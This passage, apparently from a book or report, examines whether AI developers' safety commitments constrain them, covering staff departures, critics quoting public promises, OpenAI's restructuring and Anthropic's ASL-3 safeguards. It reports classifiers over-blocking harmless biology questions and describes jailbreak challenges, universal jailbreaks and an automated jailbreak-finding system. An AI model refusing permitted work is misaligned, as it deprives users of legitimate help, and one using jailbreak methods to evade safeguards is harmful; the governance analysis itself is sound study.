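Anthropic instead gave the job of Responsible Scaling Officer to co-founders, first Sam McCandlish and then, in October 2024, Jared Kaplan. A founder has authority from the first day, as Mrs Kox did, and can make a policy binding without waiting for anyone to retire. But he also has a large stake in the company's commercial success and no outside profession to answer to. If he comes to think a rule is unwise, there may be nobody below him with enough power to keep it in force.

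The model fits AI developers least well on promotion. The agency's newcomers rose because an older generation left, whereas the leaders of AI developers are mostly in mid-career, and several founded their companies, so they are unlikely to retire soon. Fast growth could also open up senior posts. But this helps only if safety staff get a fair share of them, and a growing company also hires many people to build and sell products.

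Staff who take safety seriously are often the ones who leave AI developers. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable future systems, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, left that October. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter to colleagues about how hard it is to let values govern actions.

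Leike's complaint in particular resembles that of the two missionaries, who had a mission but no means to carry it out. Each departure removes someone who might have argued for the policy in a difficult meeting. If the people who mind most leave first, those who remain will on average be more comfortable with how things are.

It is easy, however, to read too much into these resignations. AI researchers change jobs often, and the news covers safety researchers who leave in protest, not those who stay and win an argument. Finding out whether safety staff leave unusually often would require comparing them with other staff of the same seniority. People who leave can also take their commitment to another company. Leike, for example, went to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Such a move may help the policy at the new company, but it does nothing for the policy at the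 old one. Some people who leave also criticise their old employer in public, which can put pressure on it.

Tilcsik's case was convincing because it had figures on when people in senior posts joined and what they were hired to do, and on how much of the organisation's business bypassed the rule. The same figures would be just as useful in studying an AI developer. The measure of bypassed business would be the share of models that the developer released or used internally without the full tests its framework calls for.

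A developer that relies on junior safety staff rising to senior posts may face its hardest decisions before they get there. The agency took ten years to apply its formula in full. In August 2026, less than three years after the first frontier safety framework appeared, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

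## Critics and employees who quote the organisation's own promises

A safety researcher who resigns from an AI developer loses their say in its meetings but can still quote its published promises back to it. Dissidents and campaigners have used the same tactic against organisations far more powerful than themselves. *Entrapment* is the pressure on an organisation to act on its public statements because critics can show when it doesn't.

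### From a promise to a change of conduct

Suppose a bank says in its annual report that it will not finance a dam unless the people it displaces get new homes. The bank has set a standard for itself. Two years later a campaigner visits a dam the bank helped pay for, finds families living in tents, and publishes photographs of them next to that promise.

The bank can't easily reject the complaint. If it disputes the facts, journalists can go and look at the tents. If it argues that the promise didn't cover this type of loan, it looks evasive, and if it withdraws the promise, it loses the goodwill it wanted. So it may rehouse the families or, more cheaply, make another promise, such as to check on resettlement every six months. Because the new promise answers a precise complaint, it will often be more precise than the old one, and so more useful for the next campaigner to quote.

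A campaigner who quotes a bank's own promises doesn't have to persuade anyone that large dams are wrong, because people who like dams can still agree that the bank should keep them.

The political theorist Jon Elster studied the assemblies that wrote constitutions in Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789. A delegate who wanted something for his own state or class had to defend it in public by appealing to a principle that was good for everyone. He would then look like an opportunist if he dropped the principle once it stopped suiting him. A principle that matched his interests too neatly convinced nobody, so he had to pick one that required him to give up part of what he wanted. Elster called this the civilising force of hypocrisy. It can restrain a speaker even without any critic, because he moderates his demands in advance.

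Frank Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) describes governments that were held to their own promises. Several members of the European Union stood to lose money or influence if it admitted the post-communist countries. But Western governments had said for decades that their community was open to every European democracy, and supporters of enlargement kept reminding them of it. The reluctant governments eventually agreed to enlargement, though they still thought it was against their interests. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment.

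Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, who study corporate communication, focus on how a promise affects the people who make it. They use the term *aspirational talk* for statements that describe an organisation as better than it currently is. If a delivery firm calls itself green, for example, its drivers might start asking why the vans run on diesel. On this view, a gap between words and conduct can be useful, and critics who punish every such gap may lead companies to set lower goals.

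These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the critics go away. A firm that only fears embarrassment should go back to its old ways, but one whose staff have come to believe in its promises should keep following them.

Quoting a promise works only if somebody whose opinion matters to the organisation is listening. The promise also has to be specific. A promise to run tests every three months is easy to check, but nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to "take safety seriously", so an organisation that has been embarrassed once has a reason to write more vaguely next time. Finally, the critic has to be able to survive speaking out, which was in serious doubt for Soviet dissidents.

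### Dissidents who took the law at its word

The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech, the press and assembly. The government ignored these guarantees, so most of its opponents did too. Alexander Esenin-Volpin, a Moscow mathematician, proposed treating them as binding. On 5 December 1965, the public holiday for the constitution, he and a small crowd gathered in Pushkin Square. They demanded an open trial for two arrested writers, Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel, and held up a sign asking the authorities to respect the constitution. The police broke up the gathering within minutes, and the following February a court sent both writers to labour camps.

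Volpin had a text to quote but no audience that the government needed to please. Ten years later the Helsinki Final Act helped to provide one. The United States, Canada and nearly every country in Europe signed it on 1 August 1975. The Soviet government wanted the Act because it accepted Europe's post-war borders. In exchange, Western European governments insisted on a promise to respect human rights, including freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The Act was not a treaty and no court could enforce it, but each government had to publish the text, and Soviet newspapers printed it. The signatories also agreed to meet again to review how they had carried it out.

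In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. They collected complaints from prisoners, religious minorities and people the state would not let emigrate, compared them with the promises in the Helsinki Final Act, and tried to get the results to the governments that had signed it. Similar groups appeared in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In Czechoslovakia, more than 200 people signed Charter 77, which quoted the Final Act and two United Nations human rights covenants that the government had recently published in its own collection of laws.

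These governments soon stopped arguing with the people who quoted their promises and began punishing them. The KGB arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court gave him seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. Another member, Anatoly Shcharansky, got thirteen years. The philosopher Jan Patočka, a spokesman for Charter 77, died in March 1977 after long police interrogations, and in 1979 a Czechoslovak court sentenced Václav Havel to four and a half years in prison. By September 1982 so few members of the Moscow group were still free that they disbanded it.

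Entrapment had failed up to that point, but the complaints had reached people abroad. The US Congress set up a commission in 1976 to monitor compliance with the Act, and Western diplomats raised individual cases at the review meetings. In 1986 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, began to free political prisoners, and his government later stopped jamming foreign radio stations and let more people emigrate.

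Daniel Thomas, in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), argues that the Act contributed substantially to these changes and to the end of communist rule. It gave scattered opponents a common text and made human rights a normal subject of diplomacy between East and West. When Gorbachev wanted better relations, progress on human rights was one of the conditions. Stephen Kotkin, in *Uncivil Society* (2009), gives the dissidents a much smaller role. He argues that hardly any organised opposition existed outside Poland, and that the communist establishments of Eastern Europe brought themselves down through debt, economic failure and loss of nerve once Moscow would no longer use force to save them.

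Thomas's case is strongest on the Act's narrower effects. The records of the review meetings can show that the Act changed what governments argued about. It probably also affected which prisoners the Soviet Union released and when, although Gorbachev might have freed them for domestic reasons. It is much harder to establish whether the Act helped to end communist rule, because the communist governments had so many other problems at the time.

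The timing suggests that the audience matters a great deal. The dissidents had quoted the same promises for about a decade, and suffered terribly for it, before the Soviet Union got a leader who badly wanted something from the people listening.

### Banks that began to repeat their critics

The Equator Principles are an easier test of whether critics can hold an organisation to its promises, because banks can't imprison their critics. The principles are a voluntary standard for assessing the social and environmental risks of large projects such as dams, mines and power stations. Banks usually recover their loans from the finished project's revenue, so a protest that stops construction can cost them the loan, which gave campaigners some leverage. In the early 2000s the Rainforest Action Network attacked Citigroup over fossil-fuel and logging projects, and Friends of the Earth attacked ABN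 AMRO over palm oil in Indonesia. Ten banks launched the principles in June 2003.

By September 2011 the principles had 70 signatories and nominally covered about 80% of cross-border project lending. One campaigner said that a bank only had to issue a press release to join.

In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment*, Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) studied how people talked about the principles over time. They held 42 interviews with bankers, campaigners and other experts, and collected more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010. In these documents they coded 3,921 story elements, which are recurring claims such as "almost every big bank has joined" or "this is just good PR", and looked at who made which claims and when.

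In the early years, the banks mostly described the principles as a success, saying they had spread quickly, made business sense and would soon cover the world. Campaigners replied that the principles had spread because they required so little. Interviewees said a bank could get round them by inventing extra risk grades, such as B+ and B-, to keep a project out of the strictest category, or by relabelling a project loan as ordinary corporate lending, which the principles did not cover. One banker recalled that another signatory was surprised to hear that its project finance staff needed training about the environment.

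Between 2007 and 2010 the banks talked more about putting the principles into practice. They reported on internal policies and training, and promised to do more, often without saying how or by when. Campaigners had been demanding this, and their criticism became less frequent. Haack and colleagues call the process moral entrapment. They suggest that decoupling may be temporary, because banks that keep promising to close the gap between policy and practice end up having to close it.

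The interviews contain some support for this. A campaigner said that banks would resist a proposal at a meeting and then, some years later, introduce a weaker version of it, "for example, a working group or so". A bank employee responsible for the principles said much the same, and described carrying the campaigners' demands into the bank. Employees who are hired to look after a rule and believe in it can thus find allies among outside critics, who can say things in public that an employee can't.

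However, counting stories measures what banks say, and a bank that had changed nothing about its lending could have produced the same documents. Learning to use the critics' vocabulary may even make decoupling easier to maintain. The campaigners may have gone quiet because they were satisfied, or because they were tired or had moved on. Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the criticism caused the banks to change their story, and that they have no direct evidence of how far any individual bank decoupled.

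To show that the principles had begun to bind, someone would need to find loans that a bank refused or changed because of them, and even that would not show whether the principles did any good. One campaign group complained that a bank had financed 20 projects and turned down 66 others, and that nobody knew whether any of the decisions had helped people or the environment.

The study's most persuasive evidence may come from banks that never joined. Several of their staff said they worried that the principles "may get out of control". If signing had carried no consequences, these banks would have had no reason to pass up the good publicity.

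Campaigners went on quoting the banks after the study ended. When the signatories drafted a third version of the principles in 2012, the campaign network BankTrack (2012) contrasted their claim to follow the "gold standard" with their continued lending to coal and tar sands projects. BankTrack still judged the draft an improvement, since it covered more kinds of lending and committed banks to publish more about individual projects. On climate change, though, borrowers were only asked to assess less polluting alternatives and consider them when financially feasible. The previous version was then seven years old, so progress was slow even for creeping commitment.

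### Four American banks leave

In March 2024 JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo disappeared from the list of signatories to the principles. Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024), reporting for Reuters, called this the latest in a series of departures from environmental initiatives since Republican politicians began suggesting that membership might breach antitrust rules. Citi and Wells Fargo blamed a restructuring of the organisation that runs the principles. JPMorgan said it now had its own experts and procedures and didn't need to be a member. All four said the principles would continue to inform their decisions.

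Citi had been one of the campaigners' original targets and had boasted in its reports of being a "founding signatory", according to the Sierra Club's *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities* (2024). If public commitment could make withdrawal too embarrassing for any bank, it should have done so for Citi. Less than a year later, all four banks had also left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, the industry's largest climate-finance group, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025).

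The departures count against the idea that commitment only grows. They fit Schimmelfennig's explanation better, because the audience had changed. In 2003 the people who could hurt a bank over its environmental record wanted it to join, and by 2024 some powerful people wanted it to leave. Leaving at about the same time as three rivals probably also made the decision less embarrassing.

The banks' staff may have absorbed the principles and gone on applying them, as the banks claimed. Barclays, HSBC and Deutsche Bank were still members, so the standard survived. But the banks that left are now harder to hold to their own words. Wells Fargo said that it would consider the principles "where we deem appropriate", which gives campaigners very little to use against it.

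### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI gave its critics unusually good material to quote. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its articles of incorporation state that its purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", not "the private gain of any person". By AGI it means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". According to Euronews (2026), the typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

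In 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, created a for-profit company under its control to raise money. Investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting that the company's duty to the Charter came before their financial stake. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told Congress in May 2023 that this structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to hand control of the business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. The nonprofit would run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education.

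In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to submit a brief in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. They argued that the nonprofit structure had been a critical condition of their joining, according to The Decoder. One of them, Todor Markov, called the Charter a "smoke screen" that had attracted idealistic staff without restraining the company (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). The judge refused the brief, saying that it made factual claims and didn't help with the legal questions then before her.

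The same critics had more success with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI as a charity. That month former employees, lawyers and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published an open letter to both officials. Not For Private Gain (2025) compared Altman's testimony to Congress with the new plan, safeguard by safeguard. The signatories asked why arrangements that had protected the mission in 2023 had become obstacles to it in 2024.

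OpenAI responded much as the imaginary bank did, with a further promise. "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere, and our mission will remain the same," it said in April. On 5 May it announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Lawfare quotes its explanation, which credits conversations with "civic leaders" and with the two attorneys general. OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October, after making 20 concessions to them. The campaigners compared the result with what came before in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025):

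| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission comes before profit | yes | no | only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit controls the business | yes | no | only over safety and security decisions, and through its power to appoint and remove directors |
| Promise to stop and assist a rival | yes | not by default | yes, with the rest of the Charter |
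| Nonprofit governs AGI once built | yes | no | no |
| Nonprofit receives all profits above a cap | yes | no | no, but it holds 26% of the shares and a right to more if their value rises tenfold |

The OpenAI case is better evidence than the Equator study because OpenAI had published its plan before the critics intervened. It then changed the plan, which left the nonprofit with more power, including through a safety committee that can halt a release.

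It is less clear that quoting the promises changed the outcome. The attorneys general could have gone to court, and a company might give way to that threat even if nobody quoted its promises. Still, the Charter was part of the negotiation, and a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office described it as "one of the key concessions that we got". Most likely, the company gave way because of the officials' power, and its old promises helped determine what they asked for. A developer that had never been a charity could have broken similar promises without having to satisfy these officials.

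Part of what the critics saved also has no legal force. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it would legally bind the new company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that, according to Euronews, do not mention stepping aside for anyone.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust by turning OpenAI into a business. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that OpenAI maintained in court that nobody had ever promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. That kind of denial is awkward to make in public.

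After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers thought that substantial evidence supported its finding, and she adopted it and dismissed the claims. The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Musk announced that he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

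The argument about dates shows a general weakness of entrapment. When an organisation moves away from a promise in stages, each stage may look too small to complain about, and by the time the whole change is obvious it may be too late to sue. OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019, but Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least that he was unaware of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

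Musk was also easy to discredit because he owned a competing AI company, xAI. OpenAI's lawyer told reporters that the lawsuit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Markov, by contrast, told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He had since joined Anthropic, but much of his savings was in OpenAI shares.

### What it costs an employee to speak

Employees are the critics most likely to know where practice departs from policy, but they also have the most to lose. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that spring without signing, said he had expected to give up about 85% of his family's net worth.

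After the report, Altman apologised, and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former staff from the agreements. Markov later accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew. Kokotajlo and Markov were among the twelve who tried to submit the brief in 2025. Under the old terms, anyone who had signed such an agreement would have risked a lot of money by joining them. All twelve had already left the company, which suggests that current employees still find it difficult to quote a developer's promises against it in public.

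Ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. Thirteen current and former employees of AI developers made this point in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Breaking a voluntary safety policy was not normally illegal then, so an employee who exposed a breach might have had no protection. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up anonymous reporting channels, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed.

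California has closed part of this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who reports a breach of the framework may now be reporting a breach of the law. The Act forbids developers to punish staff for such reports or to use contracts to prevent them. But it protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the most serious safety risks, and only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not cover statements to journalists or the public.

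That is a sensible way to inform officials, who may be the audience with the most power, as they were over OpenAI's Charter. But entrapment usually depends on embarrassment, and a confidential report embarrasses nobody until an official acts on it. Anthropic went further on this point in October 2024, when it promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. That promise was itself voluntary, so employees who relied on it would have had to trust the company to keep it.

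## Published safety targets as a way of directing work inside a company

A company's staff also read its public promises. Suppose a hospital announces that nobody will wait more than four hours in its emergency department. The head of radiology may never have cared much about waiting times, but she now knows that the chief executive has promised this publicly, and that her colleagues know it too. When the emergency department asks for faster scans, she will find it harder to put off the request, even if no patient or journalist ever complains.

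People at AI developers call such a target a *forcing function*, something that gets people to act by making it awkward or expensive not to. Anthropic lists an "internal forcing function" among the original purposes of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic's main example is a set of safeguards called ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4.

### What ASL-3 required and what Anthropic built

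Earlier versions of the RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its deployment standard required Anthropic to make its models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" that ability. Its security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

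Neither phrase sets a numerical target. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that the deployment standard could be read more strictly than the company read it. Anthropic took it to mean finding the most likely ways a model could help someone make such a weapon and putting significant obstacles in that person's path. The company wrote the target, interpreted it and judged whether it had met it.

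The main obstacle is a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that read what users type and what Claude writes, and block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. At first they covered only biological weapons. They are meant to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its training to refuse. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any question in a field, because it expected an amateur weapon-maker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It also offered up to $26,000 to anyone who reported a universal jailbreak, and set up slower checks to catch what the classifiers missed.

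Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. The most unusual one limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. The weights are very large files, so a thief would have to copy them slowly or set off an alarm. Employees also need a second person's approval each time they want access to the weights. The standard had anticipated that 5–10% of staff would work on security, and Anthropic reported 5.2%.

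### Getting busy departments to cooperate

Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on the RSP at Anthropic since January 2025, published an account of its effects in February 2026. He believes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks about these weapons better than they would have without something very much like the RSP. He writes that researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure for them, but that inventing the classifiers was only part of the work.

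Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, and decide which biologists could have an exemption. Someone had to make sure that partner companies selling access to Claude ran the same classifiers. These people had different bosses and other priorities, and didn't all agree about what was dangerous. If any of them had neglected their part, an attacker could have exploited that.

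According to Karnofsky, the RSP helped because everyone knew the company's leaders had publicly declared the goal. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved, and anyone who endangered the goal could expect an argument and perhaps a complaint to someone senior. He thinks that without this, some teams would have made preventing jailbreaks a priority and others wouldn't have, and the protection would have been weak.

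He describes a second effect, which began after the safeguards were in place. When colleagues proposed loosening a classifier or granting an exemption, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. Anthropic has since made these explanations more regular, and its February 2026 Risk Report has a section for changes to safeguards since the previous report.

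He calls the effect on security mixed. The RSP made the company build up its security team faster, which he thinks was good. But it also concentrated effort on protecting the weights, perhaps drawing it away from many duller improvements. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required stopping even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others understood it as a less demanding standard, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without the limits on outgoing data.

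On 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The earlier wording had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's log of changes. The new footnote may have reflected what the company had always intended, but it also made the standard easier to meet.

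### Whether the target changed what Anthropic did

The classifiers do fairly well on the three-part test of whether a rule bound a decision. Staff clearly consulted the policy, since Anthropic's reports go through the deployment standard criterion by criterion. Anthropic also published a plan for such classifiers in October 2024, seven months before switching them on, so it didn't just credit the policy afterwards for something it had done for other reasons.

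Complying also burdened the company, because the classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate work. In one test, retraining them to stop new jailbreaks raised the share of harmless advanced biology questions they blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic accepted these burdens before it had established that Claude Opus 4 needed the safeguards, and nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. But the company calls the overall burden reasonable, and it does not report having delayed the model. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if meeting a target would delay or stop a major release.

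The hardest claim to establish is that Anthropic would have done less without the target. Anthropic points out that other developers have also built classifiers for biological weapons. They may have copied Anthropic, or they may have had their own reasons, such as fear of a lawsuit, that would have applied to Anthropic too. A company full of people worried about catastrophic risks would probably have built something anyway. Karnofsky claims that it would have been weaker, and he was in a good position to judge.

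He is also far from neutral. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and he led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. His account is more believable where it is unflattering, as on security, but even there he was explaining why the old policy needed replacing.

Karnofsky's explanation of why the target worked deserves more suspicion than his claim that it worked. In May 2025 the RSP also committed Anthropic not to release a model that needed these safeguards without them, so a department that delayed the work could have held up a launch. Karnofsky thinks most of the effect came from the public goal and little from this threat. That view was convenient for him, because he was defending a rewrite of the policy that removed the threat. He may still be right, but the goal and the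 threat were both present in the ASL-3 case, so it can't show which mattered more.

### How well the safeguards worked

The classifiers were hard to beat in Anthropic's own tests. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an early version on one of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past it on all eight, and those four needed about 50 hours on average. Before the 2025 release, Anthropic tried 10,000 disguised versions of 25 dangerous biology questions, and the new classifiers blocked 99.7%. However, the classifiers it deployed were smaller than those in the public challenge and tuned to block fewer harmless questions, and Anthropic warned that they might be easier to beat.

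A more serious failure involved the outside contractors whom Anthropic pays to converse with its models and rate the answers. The classifiers did not run on any of these conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which cites the company's August 2026 Risk Report. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. A software setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody noticed.

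Anthropic later had another Claude model search the conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company also raised its February rating of the risk its models pose from "very low" to "low".

This gap opened in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3, which suggests a limit to what a target can do. Everyone may have known that customers' conversations had to go through the classifiers, but the company hadn't thought of its contractors as a danger. Having to explain changes in the next report didn't help either, because nobody had knowingly made a change. The February 2026 Risk Report came out while the classifiers were still off, and it did not cover the contractors' platforms.

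The August report did describe the failure, though. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he was sceptical of these reports at first but now thinks he was wrong, because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it did not have to. Outsiders still have to trust the company's account of much of this. METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report, but it covered the automation of AI research, not the weapons safeguards.

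There is less evidence from other developers. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. OpenAI's announcement about Astra describes what the company paused, but not how its written threshold affected the people who had to do the work.

### Targets with no penalty attached

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, in place since February 2026, comes closer to testing Karnofsky's explanation. It is a public list of dated safety goals that the company calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". If Anthropic misses a goal, it has to say so, but it doesn't have to stop anything. The table, based on Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), gives the results for five goals set that February.

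| Goal | Due | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Started two |
| Write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Publish proposals for AI policy | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met by 8 July |
| Check training data and models systematically against Claude's constitution, the document describing how Claude should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
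| Build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks that does at least as well as everyone in the reward programme | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

This is a respectable record, although Anthropic assesses its own progress and two of the five goals were only to start something or write a report. The company finished the goal that looked hardest almost three months early. Its automated system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons, and took a day or two where people had taken weeks or months. The company met its target, but the result is less reassuring about the classifiers, since a capable attacker might build a similar system.

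Anthropic also departed from its goals when something else seemed more important. After starting its two security projects, it set a deadline of 15 May for the first phase of one, then moved it to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements. In its work on the constitution, it stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and it tested its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic (2026) explains the new deadline and the end of the routine checks, but not the reduced testing. The reasons it gives may be good, but if a company can move a target whenever it has a good reason, staff will find it harder to use that target to persuade colleagues who want to ship a product.

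It was clear what would count as meeting the jailbreak goal, because Anthropic had said in advance whose results its system had to match. The constitution goal included promises to be "thorough" and "systematic", and it is much harder to tell whether a company has fallen short of those. Five goals are too few to prove that this explains the different outcomes.

### Ambitious but achievable

Karnofsky concludes that public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He contrasts ASL-3 with the safeguards that the old RSP would have required for more capable models, which people generally took to include protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought they might need that protection within about two years, and he saw no plausible way to have it by then without pausing development or slowing it drastically. Work on these safeguards lacked the urgency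 of the work on ASL-3. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make ordinary improvements and hope for more time. He also felt enormous pressure to find that models were still below the thresholds, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements.

Karnofsky compares this to a runner, who will go faster trying for a personal best than trying for the world record. The comparison is plausible, but it is easier to tell afterwards which targets were achievable. He writes that the jailbreak goal "turned out" to be achievable. If Anthropic had failed, the goal might now be an example of an overambitious target.

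The main objection is that the danger doesn't depend on what a company finds achievable, so a company can meet its targets on time and still not be safe enough. Anthropic chose its Roadmap goals partly by asking the people who would do the work whether they thought it was doable. That is a sensible way to plan a project, but not a way to find out whether the result will be safe enough. The May 2025 footnote has the same problem, because excluding sophisticated insiders from the standard did not make them less dangerous.

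Karnofsky accepts much of this. He doesn't think voluntary policies can make the risk very low on their own, and he looks to regulation for the rest. But he argues that an impossible target doesn't protect anyone either, and may distract staff from work that would. An impossible target does at least record how much protection the company once thought it needed. Anthropic now records that separately, in its recommendations for the whole industry. It could therefore meet every goal on its Roadmap while falling further behind those recommendations as its models improve.

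## Boards and safety committees whose powers lie unused

Someone needs the power to stop a company from releasing something dangerous, even when the company has met its own targets. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given such powers to bodies meant to be independent of management, but there is little public evidence so far of how those bodies use them.

Suppose a hospital has a committee that can suspend any surgeon. It meets four times a year, has no staff, and sees only the death rates that the head of surgery chooses to send. The committee has *formal authority*, because the hospital's rules give it this power, but it will probably never learn which surgeon is dangerous. Now suppose a nurse tells the committee who it is, and the committee suspends him. He brings in a third of the hospital's income and his colleagues threaten to leave with him, so within a week the hospital reinstates him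 and replaces the committee.

To have *usable authority*, a committee needs formal power, enough information and staff to know when to use it, and enough support to survive using it. Outsiders can often check the formal power by reading a charter, and they can sometimes find out about the staff. Even the committee's members may not know whether it would survive a serious confrontation until they try.

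### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board still controlled the business, and a majority of its directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The six directors were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley).

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman resigned the same day, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

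The board's complaint was largely that Altman had not kept it properly informed. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Much of the evidence against him came from a 52-page memo by Sutskever, who got most of its screenshots from Murati. The outside directors therefore depended on two executives who worked for Altman.

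Murati gave her own account in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* that Altman had once wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Murati said she did not think he had been telling the truth. If she is right, a safety committee can lose its say over a release without anybody challenging its powers, because an executive believes the committee doesn't need to see the model.

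The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer named Sutskever, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had also testified that Altman lied to or misled them. All three had voted to remove Altman, so they had a reason to defend the decision. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

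The dismissal lasted less than five days. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees admired Altman or thought the board had treated him unfairly. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal had put that deal in doubt.

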